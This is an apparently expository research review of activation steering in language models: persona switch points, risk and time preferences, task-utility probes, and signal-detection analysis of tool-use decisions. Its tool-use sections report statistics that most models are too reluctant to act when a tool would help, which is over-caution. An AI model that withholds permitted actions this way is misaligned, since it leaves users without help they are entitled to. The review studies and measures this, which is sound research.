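Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a constant shift without mentioning priors. They study a simplified language model that multiplies its activations h by a matrix W to get a score for each word. Steering with a vector v at strength m changes the scores from Wh to Wh + m · Wv. The log-odds between any two words are the difference between their scores, so they change by an amount that is proportional to m and the same for every prompt.

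If v is a difference of means and the model has learned its training data perfectly, this amount can be calculated from the data. For each word, it is the average log-probability in the texts used for the positive side of the vector minus the average in the texts used for the negative side. Suppose there are only two words, and the first has a probability of 80% in the positive texts and 20% in the negative ones. Steering at m = 1 adds about 2.8 to its log-odds, which is just enough to raise its probability from 20% to 80%. The response is S-shaped because of how scores are converted into probabilities.

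They checked this on eleven language models by having another model judge whether a concept such as joy or depression appeared in the steered text. In most cases, the concept's frequency followed an S-shaped curve as m rose. In the exceptions, the most likely next token was sometimes a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a way to steer a model without changing its activations, by adding a fixed bonus to the output scores of words typical of the desired kind of text. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of texts judged to have the target characteristic rose from 65% with a bonus of 1.0 to 85% with 1.5, then fell with larger bonuses. This kind of steering can also fail when it is too strong, even though it changes no belief inside the network.

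A bonus for one answer word can't explain Bigelow and colleagues' results, though. A bonus for Yes would help on half of the statements and hurt on the other half, which would flatten the average curve without moving its midpoint. The push has to favour Yes for some statements and No for others, so it probably acts before the network selects a word. It could still act on a prior, the evidence or a criterion.

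The idea that examples update a belief is in dispute. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a rule that any Bayesian learner must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss of a coin. If we add a toss drawn from that prediction to the prompt, the model's new prediction may go up or down, but on average it should stay at 60%. Falck and colleagues found that language models break this rule, and concluded that the models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The discount d in Bigelow and colleagues' formula also departs from simple Bayesian updating, which counts every example equally. They added it because real models learn more slowly than simple updating predicts.

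Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, applied the same formula to a different task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words from a random walk on a hidden map, so each word was a neighbour of the one before it. The map was either a 4-by-4 grid or a ring of 16 words, and the model had to continue with a valid neighbour. It could do this by working out the whole map or by copying what had followed the current word earlier in the sequence. The researchers added a floor and a ceiling to the formula, like the lapse rates of an ordinary choice curve, so N* marks the point halfway between them.

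When Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks from the two maps, the switch point for the grid came later as the share of ring text grew. They take this as evidence against simple copying. On its own it is weak evidence, because a sequence that is half ring text contains half as many grid steps as an all-grid sequence of the same length. A model that only copied would also need a longer sequence to get the same number of grid steps.

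Their steering results are more informative. They built a vector from the difference between grid and ring walks. Adding it at m = 5 while the model read ring walks moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards those it makes for the grid. A negative m had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and the same was true of vectors built after shuffling the grid and ring labels. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably both infers the map and copies earlier steps. If so, a curve can fit the belief formula well even when part of the behaviour comes from copying.

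The readings in the table predict different results after the steering stops. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the vector acts throughout, including while the model computes its answer, so a constant push on the answer would appear at every number of examples, whether or not the model had formed a belief. If steering sets a prior, its effect should last after the vector is removed, and new examples should add to it in the usual way.

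Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran a test of this kind with coin tosses. They built a vector from the difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it only at the last few tokens of a record. They then let the model read sixteen new tosses without steering and measured how much of the vector's original effect on the model's prediction of the next toss remained. For comparison, they measured how much of a real record's effect survived the same sixteen tosses. An ideal observer who saw sixteen tosses and then sixteen more would keep 53% of the effect of the first sixteen.

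| Model | Effect of the vector that remained | Effect of a real record that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | at most 24% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, vector added at 16 tokens | 40% | 29% |

In the two smaller models, the new tosses almost erased the effect of steering. The effect survived an unrelated passage of the same length about a library, so time alone was not the cause. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of steering lasted at least as well as the effect of a real record. This may be because most layers of that model carry a running summary forward instead of accessing the earlier text directly, but Li and colleagues had no comparable model without this design to check.

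The experiments suggest that most models keep no count of the evidence behind a prediction and work it out again from the text each time. A vector added once leaves no text to reread, so its effect disappears when new evidence arrives. Another experiment added a vector meant to represent the amount of evidence itself, computed from the difference between records of 64 and 8 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short record with this vector added carried only as much weight as 3 to 5 new tosses, compared with 17 for a real record of 64. This makes it less likely that steering works like adding extra examples, although the experiment did not use a persona vector.

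Bigelow and colleagues also use Llama-3.1-8B in their main experiments. Li and colleagues agree that a vector kept in place adds a constant to the log-odds, but say that the formula doesn't cover a vector added only once. So in Llama-3.1-8B, steering may move the switch point by a predictable amount only because the vector is still being added when the model answers. One could test whether this is also true of the personas by adding the vector only to a passage before the first example, then comparing N* with the value the formula predicts for steering throughout.

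## Can steering change how much a language model values an option?

Bigelow and colleagues moved the point at which a model adopts a persona. Testing whether steering can change how much a model values an option requires a choice between goods, like the monkeys' choices between juices. Two studies from 2026 each do part of this test. One varies the size of a prize and the other steers a particular option, but neither does both.

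### A sure amount or a gamble

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a choice between a sure 50 coins and an even chance of winning n coins. (The paper calls the coins "tokens", a word that also means pieces of text.) The experiment varied n from 10 to 180 in steps of five, with 40 agents at each prize. The unsteered agents are all the same model with the same instructions, so their answers differ only through random sampling.

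Fan and colleagues find the switch point, here the prize at which half the agents gamble, by drawing a straight line between the two tested prizes on either side of one half:

n* = n₁ + (n₂ − n₁) · (0.5 − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that gamble at the prizes n₁ and n₂. If 30% gamble for 120 coins and 70% for 125, the switch point is 122.5. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it ignores everything except those two points, so it gives no estimate of the slope or the lapse rates.

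An agent that cares only about average winnings switches at 100 coins. The unsteered model switched at about 125 in one set-up, which looks like risk aversion. It switched at about 100 in another set-up, where the researchers ran the model on their own hardware and let it answer in free text. A steered switch point is therefore hard to interpret without an unsteered baseline from the same set-up.

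Fan and colleagues also used the ultimatum game, in which another player has 100 coins and offers the model some of them. If the model accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The unsteered model began to accept at about 30 coins. They treat accepting low offers as altruism, but a player who wanted only coins would also accept every offer, so a lower threshold could mean more self-interest.

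They steered the model in two ways. The first used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations h as a long list z in which most entries are zero. Each entry is a feature, and another language model labels it by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer, one raises a feature and converts the list back:

z = encode(h), z′ = z + m · eᵢ, h′ = decode(z′),

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The autoencoder had 65,536 features at layer 50 of 80. For the lottery, the researchers raised one feature labelled as willingness to take risks for a goal and another labelled as carrying out risky operations that require caution. Judging by its label, the second might just as well make the model more careful.

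| Condition | Where the model switches to the gamble |
|---|---|
| No steering | About 125 coins |
| Two features raised by 0.6 and 0.4 | Gradual rise from about 75 |
| Two features raised by 0.7 and 0.5 | 65 to 70 |
| Prompt describing the agent as barely risky | No change |
| Prompt describing the agent as slightly risky | 20 to 25 |

Stronger steering moved the switch point farther, while a small change to the prompt's wording had either no effect or an extreme one. Fan and colleagues describe the curve as sharper at the higher strength but did not fit slopes, so their results don't show whether the curve shifted without changing slope. They also report that the feature that ranked first under steering was not among the most active features in the unsteered model. Raising that feature can change the choice, but the unsteered model may make little use of it.

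The other method used a linear probe at layer 48. The researchers labelled each unsteered trial by whether the model gambled, trained the probe to predict the label from the activations, and steered along the probe's direction. The probe was right on 82% of held-out trials. They placed the switch point anywhere from about 30 to 200 coins by adjusting the steering strength, with an average error of about 2 coins. In the ultimatum game, they set acceptance thresholds from 30 to 60. The same procedure moved switch points over a wide range in a smaller model, Qwen-2-7B.

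For each target, they tried a coarse range of strengths and then narrowed it by binary search until the measured switch point was close enough. This search gives a small error whenever the target can be reached, so the small error does not mean that they predicted the switch points.

Prompting worked less well than the probe in the lottery and about as well in the ultimatum game. Fan and colleagues put six worked examples in the prompt and varied how many ended in the gamble. The lottery switch point stayed between 97 and 101 coins even when all six did. Asking the model to reason first made it more cautious, moving the switch point to about 140 coins. In the ultimatum game, changing the examples moved the acceptance threshold from about 40 coins to about 10, as wide a range as the probe produced.

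### Did the model come to like risk?

Economists often describe an attitude to risk by the curvature of a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each amount of money. Suppose the model values x coins at x^ρ. It is indifferent when the average value of the gamble equals the value of the sure amount:

0.5 · n^ρ = 50^ρ, so n* = 50 · 2^(1/ρ).

The switch point is 100 when ρ = 1. The unsteered switch point of 125 corresponds to ρ = 0.76. Steered switch points of 200 and 70 correspond to ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 2.1, respectively.

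No value of ρ above zero gives a switch point of 50 or less. An agent that wants more coins will never prefer an even chance of 30 to a certain 50, because even the winning outcome is worse. Yet the probe moved the switch point to about 30, and one prompt moved it to between 20 and 25. Something other than the model's attitude to risk must have changed in these cases. The model may be choosing the gamble for its own sake, misreading the prize or favouring the word "risky". The same direction produced the switch points above 50, so they may also reflect something other than attitude to risk.

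The probe's training suggests that steering may make the model misrepresent the size of the prize. The researchers describe using prompts that differ only in the prize and training the probe on activations at each prompt's last token, before the model answers. Two agents offered the same prize therefore have the same activations, even if one gambles and the other doesn't. The probe can only learn to distinguish large prizes, for which the model usually gambles, from small ones. Steering along its direction may make the model represent 30 coins as 130. For the same reason, the "altruism" probe can only distinguish generous offers from mean ones.

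A simple test would be to remove the risk by having the model choose, under the same steering, between a guaranteed 50 coins and a guaranteed n coins. If steering changed only its attitude to risk, it should still switch at n = 50. If steering makes n look larger, it should switch at a smaller n.

Another test would be to predict a new switch point. Suppose a certain steering strength moves the switch point from 125 to 70 coins, and the experimenter then doubles the sure amount to 100 without changing the strength. If steering changed ρ, the new switch point should be 140. If it instead added 55 coins to the apparent prize, the switch point should be 195, down from 250 without steering.

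Varying the probability of winning would help too, because a gamble that always has an even chance can't separate the value of the prize from the weight the model gives to a 50% chance. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a design that can. For a prize G with probability p, it estimates the *certainty equivalent* S*, the sure amount that the model treats as equally good, and fits

u(S*) = w(p) · u(G),

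where u is the utility of an amount and w(p) is the weight given to the probability. Comparing the fits with and without steering towards an emotion such as fear shows whether u, w or both have changed.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector from certainty equivalents. They asked Gemma-2-9B for the sure amount it considered equal in value to each of many gambles, then used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted the answers. They built another vector from the model's choices between pairs of gambles. Both vectors made the model more or less willing to take risks, depending on the sign, while a vector built from words about risk and safety had little effect. They tested the choices on four fixed gambles, so they measured changes in choice probabilities rather than how far the certainty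 equivalent moved.

### Steering one option

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which one to do. From many such choices, they inferred a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats a task's utility as a noisy quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In its standard form,

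P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. Only differences in utility matter, so the scale has no natural zero, and its unit is arbitrary.

They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. The message contained only that task, so the probe could not be detecting which of two options the model was about to choose. The correlation between predicted and inferred utility was 0.867 on 1,000 unseen tasks and 0.834 when the probe was tested on a topic left out of training. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model did worse, so the first probe's direction seems to carry more than a description of the task.

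The researchers also changed the model's preferences while keeping the task fixed. In one test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the person found a subject dull instead of loving it. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task related to that subject had the largest change in probe score of the 50 tasks. In another test, they had the model play an evil character. Without the character, harmful tasks scored 4.52 below similar harmless ones, and with it they scored 1.15 above. The text-encoder probe still scored the harmful tasks lower.

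The researchers steered the model at layer 23 by adding the probe's direction to the words describing task A and subtracting it from those describing task B. They expressed the strength m as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer. The probability of choosing A was about 0.99 at m = 0.06 and about 0.01 at m = −0.06. These figures are one result, because a negative m adds the direction to B and subtracts it from A, and the researchers pooled both orders of presentation. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The researchers call the range of strengths exploratory because they chose 0.06 after seeing the results.

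Steering only the words that describe an option tests its value more specifically than steering the whole prompt. Suppose that

log-odds of A = (V_A + b · m_A) − (V_B + b · m_B) + p,

where V_A and V_B are the values of the tasks, m_A and m_B are the steering strengths on their words, b is the effect per unit and p is a preference for whichever position A occupies. If the experimenter steers the whole prompt equally, m_A = m_B and the change in value cancels out. Any shift that remains must come from something else, such as a change in p. If she steers only A's words, the choice should move towards A whether A comes first or second. In the lottery, Fan and colleagues steered the last fifth of the text, which doesn't correspond to either option, so the shift can't be assigned to the gamble or to the sure amount.

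Steering one task alone had about half the effect of steering both in opposite directions. When both tasks were harmless, lowering a task's value worked much better than raising it. When at least one was harmful, raising and lowering had nearly equal effects. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks so highly that there is little room to raise them. Results for the evil character, which tends to dislike harmless tasks, support this explanation. Raising the value of one of two harmless tasks increased the character's probability of choosing it to more than 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary assistant. Predictions of how much steering will shift a choice may therefore need to account for how much the model already values the option.

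### Why the best layer for prediction is not the best for steering

The probe predicted utilities on new topics best at layer 32, but steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at layer 23. The probe also predicted utilities well at layer 23, where the correlation on familiar topics was 0.874. By layer 32, the model may have finished using the words of each task to make its choice. If so, the activations there would still show how much it values the task, but changing them would have little effect.

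Gilg and colleagues found further support for this account by running the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copying the activations at the end-of-turn token into the original run. Copying a single layer often reversed the model's choice if the layer was between 28 and 34, but hardly ever if it was before 25 or from 35 on. The model seems to evaluate the tasks first at the words that describe them, and then to gather the result at the end of the message.

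Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found a similar gap in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B (*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, 2026). A probe best distinguished short-term from long-term answers at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At its strongest, steering multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. They don't report an indifference point.

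In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering hardly worked at any layer. The probe's correlation was 0.946, higher than in Gemma, but the largest swing in choice across six layers was only 0.06. Strengths up to 40 times as large raised it to at most 0.17. This was a pilot on ten pairs. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the weak effect may be due to the model's design, in which only some parts of the network process each token.

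### Value or compliance with a persona?

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and steered with the direction they had found without any persona. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task still went from about 0.05 to 0.95.

The same direction also affects open-ended answers. Adding it under the evil persona raised the answers' evilness, as rated by another model, from 3.1 to 4.9, while without a persona the rating stayed close to its minimum of 1. This suggests a different explanation for the results, that the direction makes the model comply more with its persona rather than making a task more attractive.

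Gilg and colleagues reply that compliance would push the evil persona towards harmful tasks whichever task they steered. But when they steered a harmless task up and a harmful one down, the evil persona chose the harmless task. Steering also worked when they moved the persona's description to an earlier message, with a range of 0.10 to 0.90 instead of 0.06 to 0.94. They also note that they trained the probe without any persona, but grant that this is an argument and not experimental evidence, since a direction for compliance could still correlate with the assistant's preferences.

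The evil persona's harmless choices are strong evidence against general compliance, but they don't rule out a more local kind, in which the vector marks the steered words as what the instructions call for. Any persona would then choose the marked task, because the model has just been told to choose one. Or the vector might simply make the steered task more noticeable. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't exclude all such explanations.

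### How much extra for waiting?

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, measured how far steering moved an indifference point. They offered Qwen3-32B a choice between money now and money later, varying the delay from an hour to ten years and the ratio M of the later amount to the earlier one from 1 to 100. Their steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for long-term and short-term answers to other questions, such as where a company wants to be in ten years and what it can deliver in 30 days. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token, so the steering did not target either offer.

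They estimated the indifference point from the average share of "now" choices:

ln M* = (average share choosing "now") × ln 100.

The formula averages over the logarithm of M. If the model always takes the money now at ratios below some threshold and always waits at ratios above it, the formula returns that threshold. But it also returns a number when there is no such threshold, and it would return 10 for a model that answered at random.

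At layer 40, with a vector of length 1, the average indifference point over all delays was 2.67 without steering, 8.34 at m = −128 and 1.12 at m = 128. On average, the unsteered model treated $267 later as equal to $100 now, and steering it towards the short term raised that amount to $834. An indifference point of 8.34 is close to the 10 that random answers would give, but the steered model's answers depended on the delay, which random answers would not. When the delay was ten years, it always took the money now.

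Negative steering raised the natural log of the indifference point, M*, by 1.14, and positive steering lowered it by 0.87. M* can't fall below 1, so from its starting value of 2.67, its log could fall by at most 0.98. Positive steering came close to that limit, so the larger shift under negative steering doesn't show that negative steering is stronger.

The most useful result is that the shift was larger for longer delays. People's choices often roughly fit a rule in which a delay of t days calls for a ratio of M* = 1 + rt, where r measures impatience. Steering could raise r, or it could make the model lean towards "now" by the same factor at every delay. The table uses invented numbers, starting from r = 0.003:

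| Delay | No steering | Three times as impatient | Fixed lean towards "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.02 | 1.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 year | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 12 | 34 | 24 |

At a one-year delay, the two explanations predict almost the same ratio. At a one-week delay, the fixed lean would make the model require twice the money. Mráz and Shenk found that most of the movement occurred at long delays, which fits a change in impatience better than a fixed lean. However, the floor at 1 hides some possible movement at short delays.

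Mráz and Shenk also tried random vectors of the same length. Across seven layers, the indifference point under their own vector was 4.6 to 14.5 times as high at m = −128 as at m = 128. With random vectors, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. However, their strongest steering was up to about two thirds of the normal length of the activations, compared with 6% in Gilg and colleagues' experiment. They also caution that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the vector may represent more than time.

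### Putting a price on the steered option

The missing experiment would measure in coins how steering one option changes its value to the model. The model could choose between task A, which pays nothing, and task B, which pays n coins. The experimenter would vary n while steering only the words that describe A, and should state the payment in a separate sentence so that the steering vector isn't applied to the number.

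Suppose that, without steering, the log-odds of choosing A are 2 − 0.1n, where n is the payment in coins, so the model switches to B at 20 coins. With the payment fixed at 20, a researcher steers A at m = 0.01 and finds that the probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 62%, an increase of 0.5 in log-odds. At m = 0.02, the increase should be 1.0 and the switch point should be 30 coins.

If the vector raises the value of A, it should raise the switch point by 10 coins against every rival task, provided coins count equally in each comparison. The slope should stay at 0.1 because the vector does not affect the payment. Steering B instead of A should lower the switch point to 10 coins, unless the model already values B so highly that B's value has little room to rise.

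An experimenter could make a bolder prediction from the probe without any steering data. The probe's score is w · h + b, so adding m times the unit vector w/‖w‖ to h raises the score by m‖w‖ utility units. If she had also inferred the utility of each payment from unsteered choices, she could convert those units into coins. The results at different layers suggest that this prediction would often fail, because at layer 32 the vector changes the score by m‖w‖ but has little effect on the choice.

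Coins may not affect the model's choices, just as the stated penalties and rewards often had no significant effect in Mikaelson and colleagues' game. The experimenter should therefore run the unsteered sweep first and, if the curve is flat, vary something else, such as the number of problems in task B.

She could also ask the model which task it would rather skip. If steering makes the model value A more, it should name A less often in reply to this question. If steering only makes A more noticeable or marks it as the right answer, the model should name A more often in reply to both questions.

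## Does steering move the evidence, the threshold or only the answer word?

A steered model may choose an option more often because the evidence for that option looks stronger, because the model requires less evidence to choose it, or because the model favours the word that stands for it. Signal-detection theory is the standard way to separate how well an observer reads evidence from how much evidence the observer requires.

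### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose someone has to say whether a faint light was on. Her internal signal varies from trial to trial, even when the light does not, and she answers Yes whenever the signal exceeds a level called her criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can adjust this criterion to the payoffs for right and wrong answers.

Let H be the hit rate, the share of Yes answers when the light was on, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of Yes answers when it was off. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the signal is normally distributed and varies equally with the light on and off, then

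d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)].

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average signals with the light on and off, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is positive for someone reluctant to answer Yes and negative for someone inclined to.

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives an example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. Here H = 0.8 and F = 0.4, so d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c = −0.29. A more reluctant observer with 15 hits and 5 false alarms would have the same d′, but a c of +0.29. Both observers would be right on 35 of 50 trials, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference in c.

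A shift in c, like a shift in the choice curve, doesn't show where in the observer it arises. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* interprets a shift in c as a bias in seeing motion, partly because it found a matching asymmetry in brain activity.

An intervention that should affect only the criterion may also affect sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, works like a change in payoffs. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased sensitivity. Temperature can change both the answer and the model's confidence in it, so the two effects are hard to separate.

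### Scoring the evidence for using a tool

Signal-detection theory needs only two kinds of trial, but a choice curve needs graded evidence. Dong and colleagues, whose tool-use study came up earlier, compute the evidence by a rule. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state of the situation is a whole number v, with 0 as normal. The tool pushes the state in a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, by an amount μ of 1, 2 or 3. The score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

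score = |v| − |v + δμ|.

The right answer is Yes if the score is above zero. For example, a blanket warms a person by one step and an ice bath cools a person by two:

| Person | Tool | State before | State after | Score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold | Blanket | −1 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold | Ice bath | −1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot | Ice bath | +2 | 0 | +2 | Yes |
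| Very hot | Blanket | +2 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slightly hot | Ice bath | +1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The first four questions require the same knowledge about blankets and ice baths, so a model must also read the person's state to get them all right. The full set has 1,880 questions, with scores from −3 to +3. Two language models supplied the direction and size of each tool's effect. A third model checked a sample of 150, and its sizes were all within one step of the recorded ones, but only two thirds matched exactly.

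The researchers fit the S-shaped choice curve without lapse rates, using the score as the swept feature. The tools and situations differ at each level, unlike in a sweep in a single maze, so a model's knowledge of particular tools also affects the curve.

A short derivation explains why, as mentioned earlier, the switch point on this curve tracks the criterion divided by sensitivity. Suppose there are two levels of evidence a distance D apart, centred on x̄. The internal signal rises by d′ standard deviations over that distance, so a criterion c standard deviations above the midpoint corresponds to a switch point of

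x* = x̄ + D · c/d′.

For the tool questions, x̄ is −0.09 and D is 3.22. If c stays at 0.5 while d′ rises from 1 to 2, the switch point falls from 1.52 to 0.72.

The median shares of Yes answers, from the 21 models whose fitted switch point fell within the tested range, show why the researchers use the switch points only for their sign and rank:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
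| Median share of Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The jump described earlier comes between −1 and 0 because the models accept slight overshoots, which score 0, about as often as helpful actions. The fitted switch point mostly reflects how often the model accepts helpful tools, and in 9 of the 21 models the Yes rate never reaches one half. A positive switch point means the model answers Yes too rarely, but a value of +2 does not mean it needs two steps of improvement before acting.

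By this measure, 18 of the 21 models are too reluctant to act. Size alone does not explain the differences, because two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model have switch points of +2.18 and −1.10. A model's switch point on these questions also does not predict its c on When2Call, a benchmark about calling software tools (the correlation across 18 models was −0.01).

### Steering the decision to act

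In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that six models called tools too readily on When2Call, and traced this to a constant offset. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a list of features, to find features linked to calling and not calling. The models were neutral only when the features for not calling were more active than those for calling. They then calculated the steering needed to cancel this offset. Applying it improved overall accuracy and hardly reduced accuracy on requests that needed a tool.

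This comes close to predicting a shift in advance, since Dong and colleagues calculated the correction from a measured offset. But an improvement in accuracy is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any moderate push against calling should help a model that calls too often. They also point out that the offset is on each model's own internal scale and that the method does not measure sensitivity separately.

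Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's last-token activations, about 60% of the way through the network, to predict the model's own Yes or No answers to the tool questions. They then added the probe's direction while the model answered 600 When2Call examples, half of which required a tool. On this benchmark, the model chooses by letter between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying it can't help and answering directly.

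| Model | Call rate, unsteered | Call rate, steered | c, unsteered | c, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% | 29% | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| Mistral-24B | 37% | 55% | +0.39 | −0.13 |
| phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 |

The criterion (c) moved towards acting in all five models, but the researchers chose each steering strength to lower c as far as possible while keeping sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its original value. The table therefore can't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. When they chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half, the shift in c persisted in every model except phi-4.

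They repeated the experiment with eleven more models and compared the shifts with two controls. In the first, they used random directions and one at right angles to the probe's, all of the same length, and required the probe's direction to have at least three times the largest effect of any of these. In the second, they removed from the probe's direction any overlap with directions for refusal, sycophancy and general engagement, and required at least half of the shift to remain.

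Eleven of the sixteen models moved significantly towards acting. Only four passed both controls and responded steadily to increasing strength: Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b, Mistral-24B and Command-R. In Qwen3.5-27B, a control direction produced a larger shift than the probe's direction. Gemma-3-27b, one of the eleven, made significantly more calls, but its criterion hardly moved. So the probe's direction has a specific effect on the decision to act in some models, but the recipe often fails to find such a direction.

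The researchers also trained probes on questions that asked whether using the tool would be *unwise*, so that Yes meant not acting. The direction from these probes should point opposite to the original if the original stood for readiness to act, and the same way if it stood for the word "Yes". In three of the four models tested, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.06. In gemma-3-12b, the cosine was −0.34. Neither simple reading fits these results, so the researchers rely on how the models behave when steered.

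### Training a model on its own steered copy

Steering may work only while the vector is present. To make the change permanent, Dong and colleagues trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies. They trained on half of the tool questions and tested on the other half, which had different tools and situations.

| Model | Slope before | Slope after | Switch point before | Switch point after |
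|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

The shifts in the switch point exceeded twice their standard error in three models and fell just short in gemma-3-12b. Copies trained on a randomly steered model moved at most a fifth as far. No slope changed significantly, but the equivalence test was conclusive for only two of the four models. Mistral-24B's slope fell from 0.59 to 0.42, a large enough drop that the model may have lost sensitivity.

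Other evidence suggests that sensitivity stayed about the same. Each of 354 test pairs had two questions about the same tool in opposite states, and the tool helped in only one of them. The original Qwen3-8B leaned more towards Yes on that question in 69% of pairs, and the trained model did so in 68 to 69%. Training made the model more likely to say Yes to both questions but did not change how well it ranked them.

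The researchers used a similar ranking measure, the AUC, on five other benchmarks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example where the model should act gets a higher score for acting than one where it shouldn't. The AUC does not depend on the criterion, and it changed by less than 0.02 in every case. But d′ can change when only the criterion moves, if the internal signal varies more for one kind of example than for the other. On a benchmark that asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, the d′ of Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell slightly. Looking only at d′ would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model had become better at judging the problems.

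For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the correct answers. This raised the slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, so the test can detect a gain in sensitivity. It also brought the switch points close to zero. Training on the steered copies raised accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, as expected from correcting a reluctance to act.

### Readiness to act or a preference for "Yes"?

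In the original tool questions, "Yes" means acting, so a model that has become more inclined to act gives the same answers as one that has only become more inclined to say "Yes". To tell these apart, Dong and colleagues also asked each question in three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means acting.

Let τ be the switch point that reflects the evidence required for acting, and b the shift caused by a preference for No. With answers recoded as acting or not acting, the switch points are

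original wording: τ + b

reversed wording: τ − b.

τ is the average of the two switch points, and b is half their difference. For phi-4, the switch points were +1.45 with the original wording and +2.93 on average with the reversed wordings, which gives τ = 2.19 and b = −0.74. It is reluctant to act, but its slight preference for Yes partly hides this under the original wording. For GLM-4-32B, the switch points were +2.56 and −4.28, which gives τ = −0.86 and b = 3.42. It isn't reluctant to act, but it looked that way under the original wording because it tends to answer No under either wording.

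The three Qwen3.5 models tested behaved like GLM-4-32B, but the other twelve of the sixteen models remained reluctant to act after this correction. Reluctance can also arise when a model produces no answer word. JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, had a switch point of +1.35.

The same method shows what the trained models had learned from their steered copies. If training made a model readier to act, it should act more often under both wordings. A preference for Yes should make it act more under the original wording and less under the reversed ones. The researchers split the change in how often it acted into a part shared by both wordings and a part that flipped:

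| Model | Change, original wording | Change, reversed wordings | Shared part | Flipping part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +30 points | −11 points | +9 | +20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +7 | −3 | +2 | +5 |
| gemma-3-12b | +9 | −11 | −1 | +10 |
| Mistral-24B | +21 | −3 | +9 | +12 |

In all four models, most of the change was a preference for Yes, and in gemma-3-12b all of it was. The sideways shift of the switch point, with no significant change in slope, therefore came largely from the choice of answer word.

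Some of the effect carried over to tests whose answers don't use the word "Yes". The researchers trained another set of copies on a simpler teacher, the original model with a constant added to the score of "Yes". They chose the constant so that this teacher said "Yes" as often as the steered model. If the copies trained on the steered model had learned only to prefer "Yes", they should have behaved like the new copies on When2Call, where the answers are letters, and on a test where the model writes a function call or declines in its own words.

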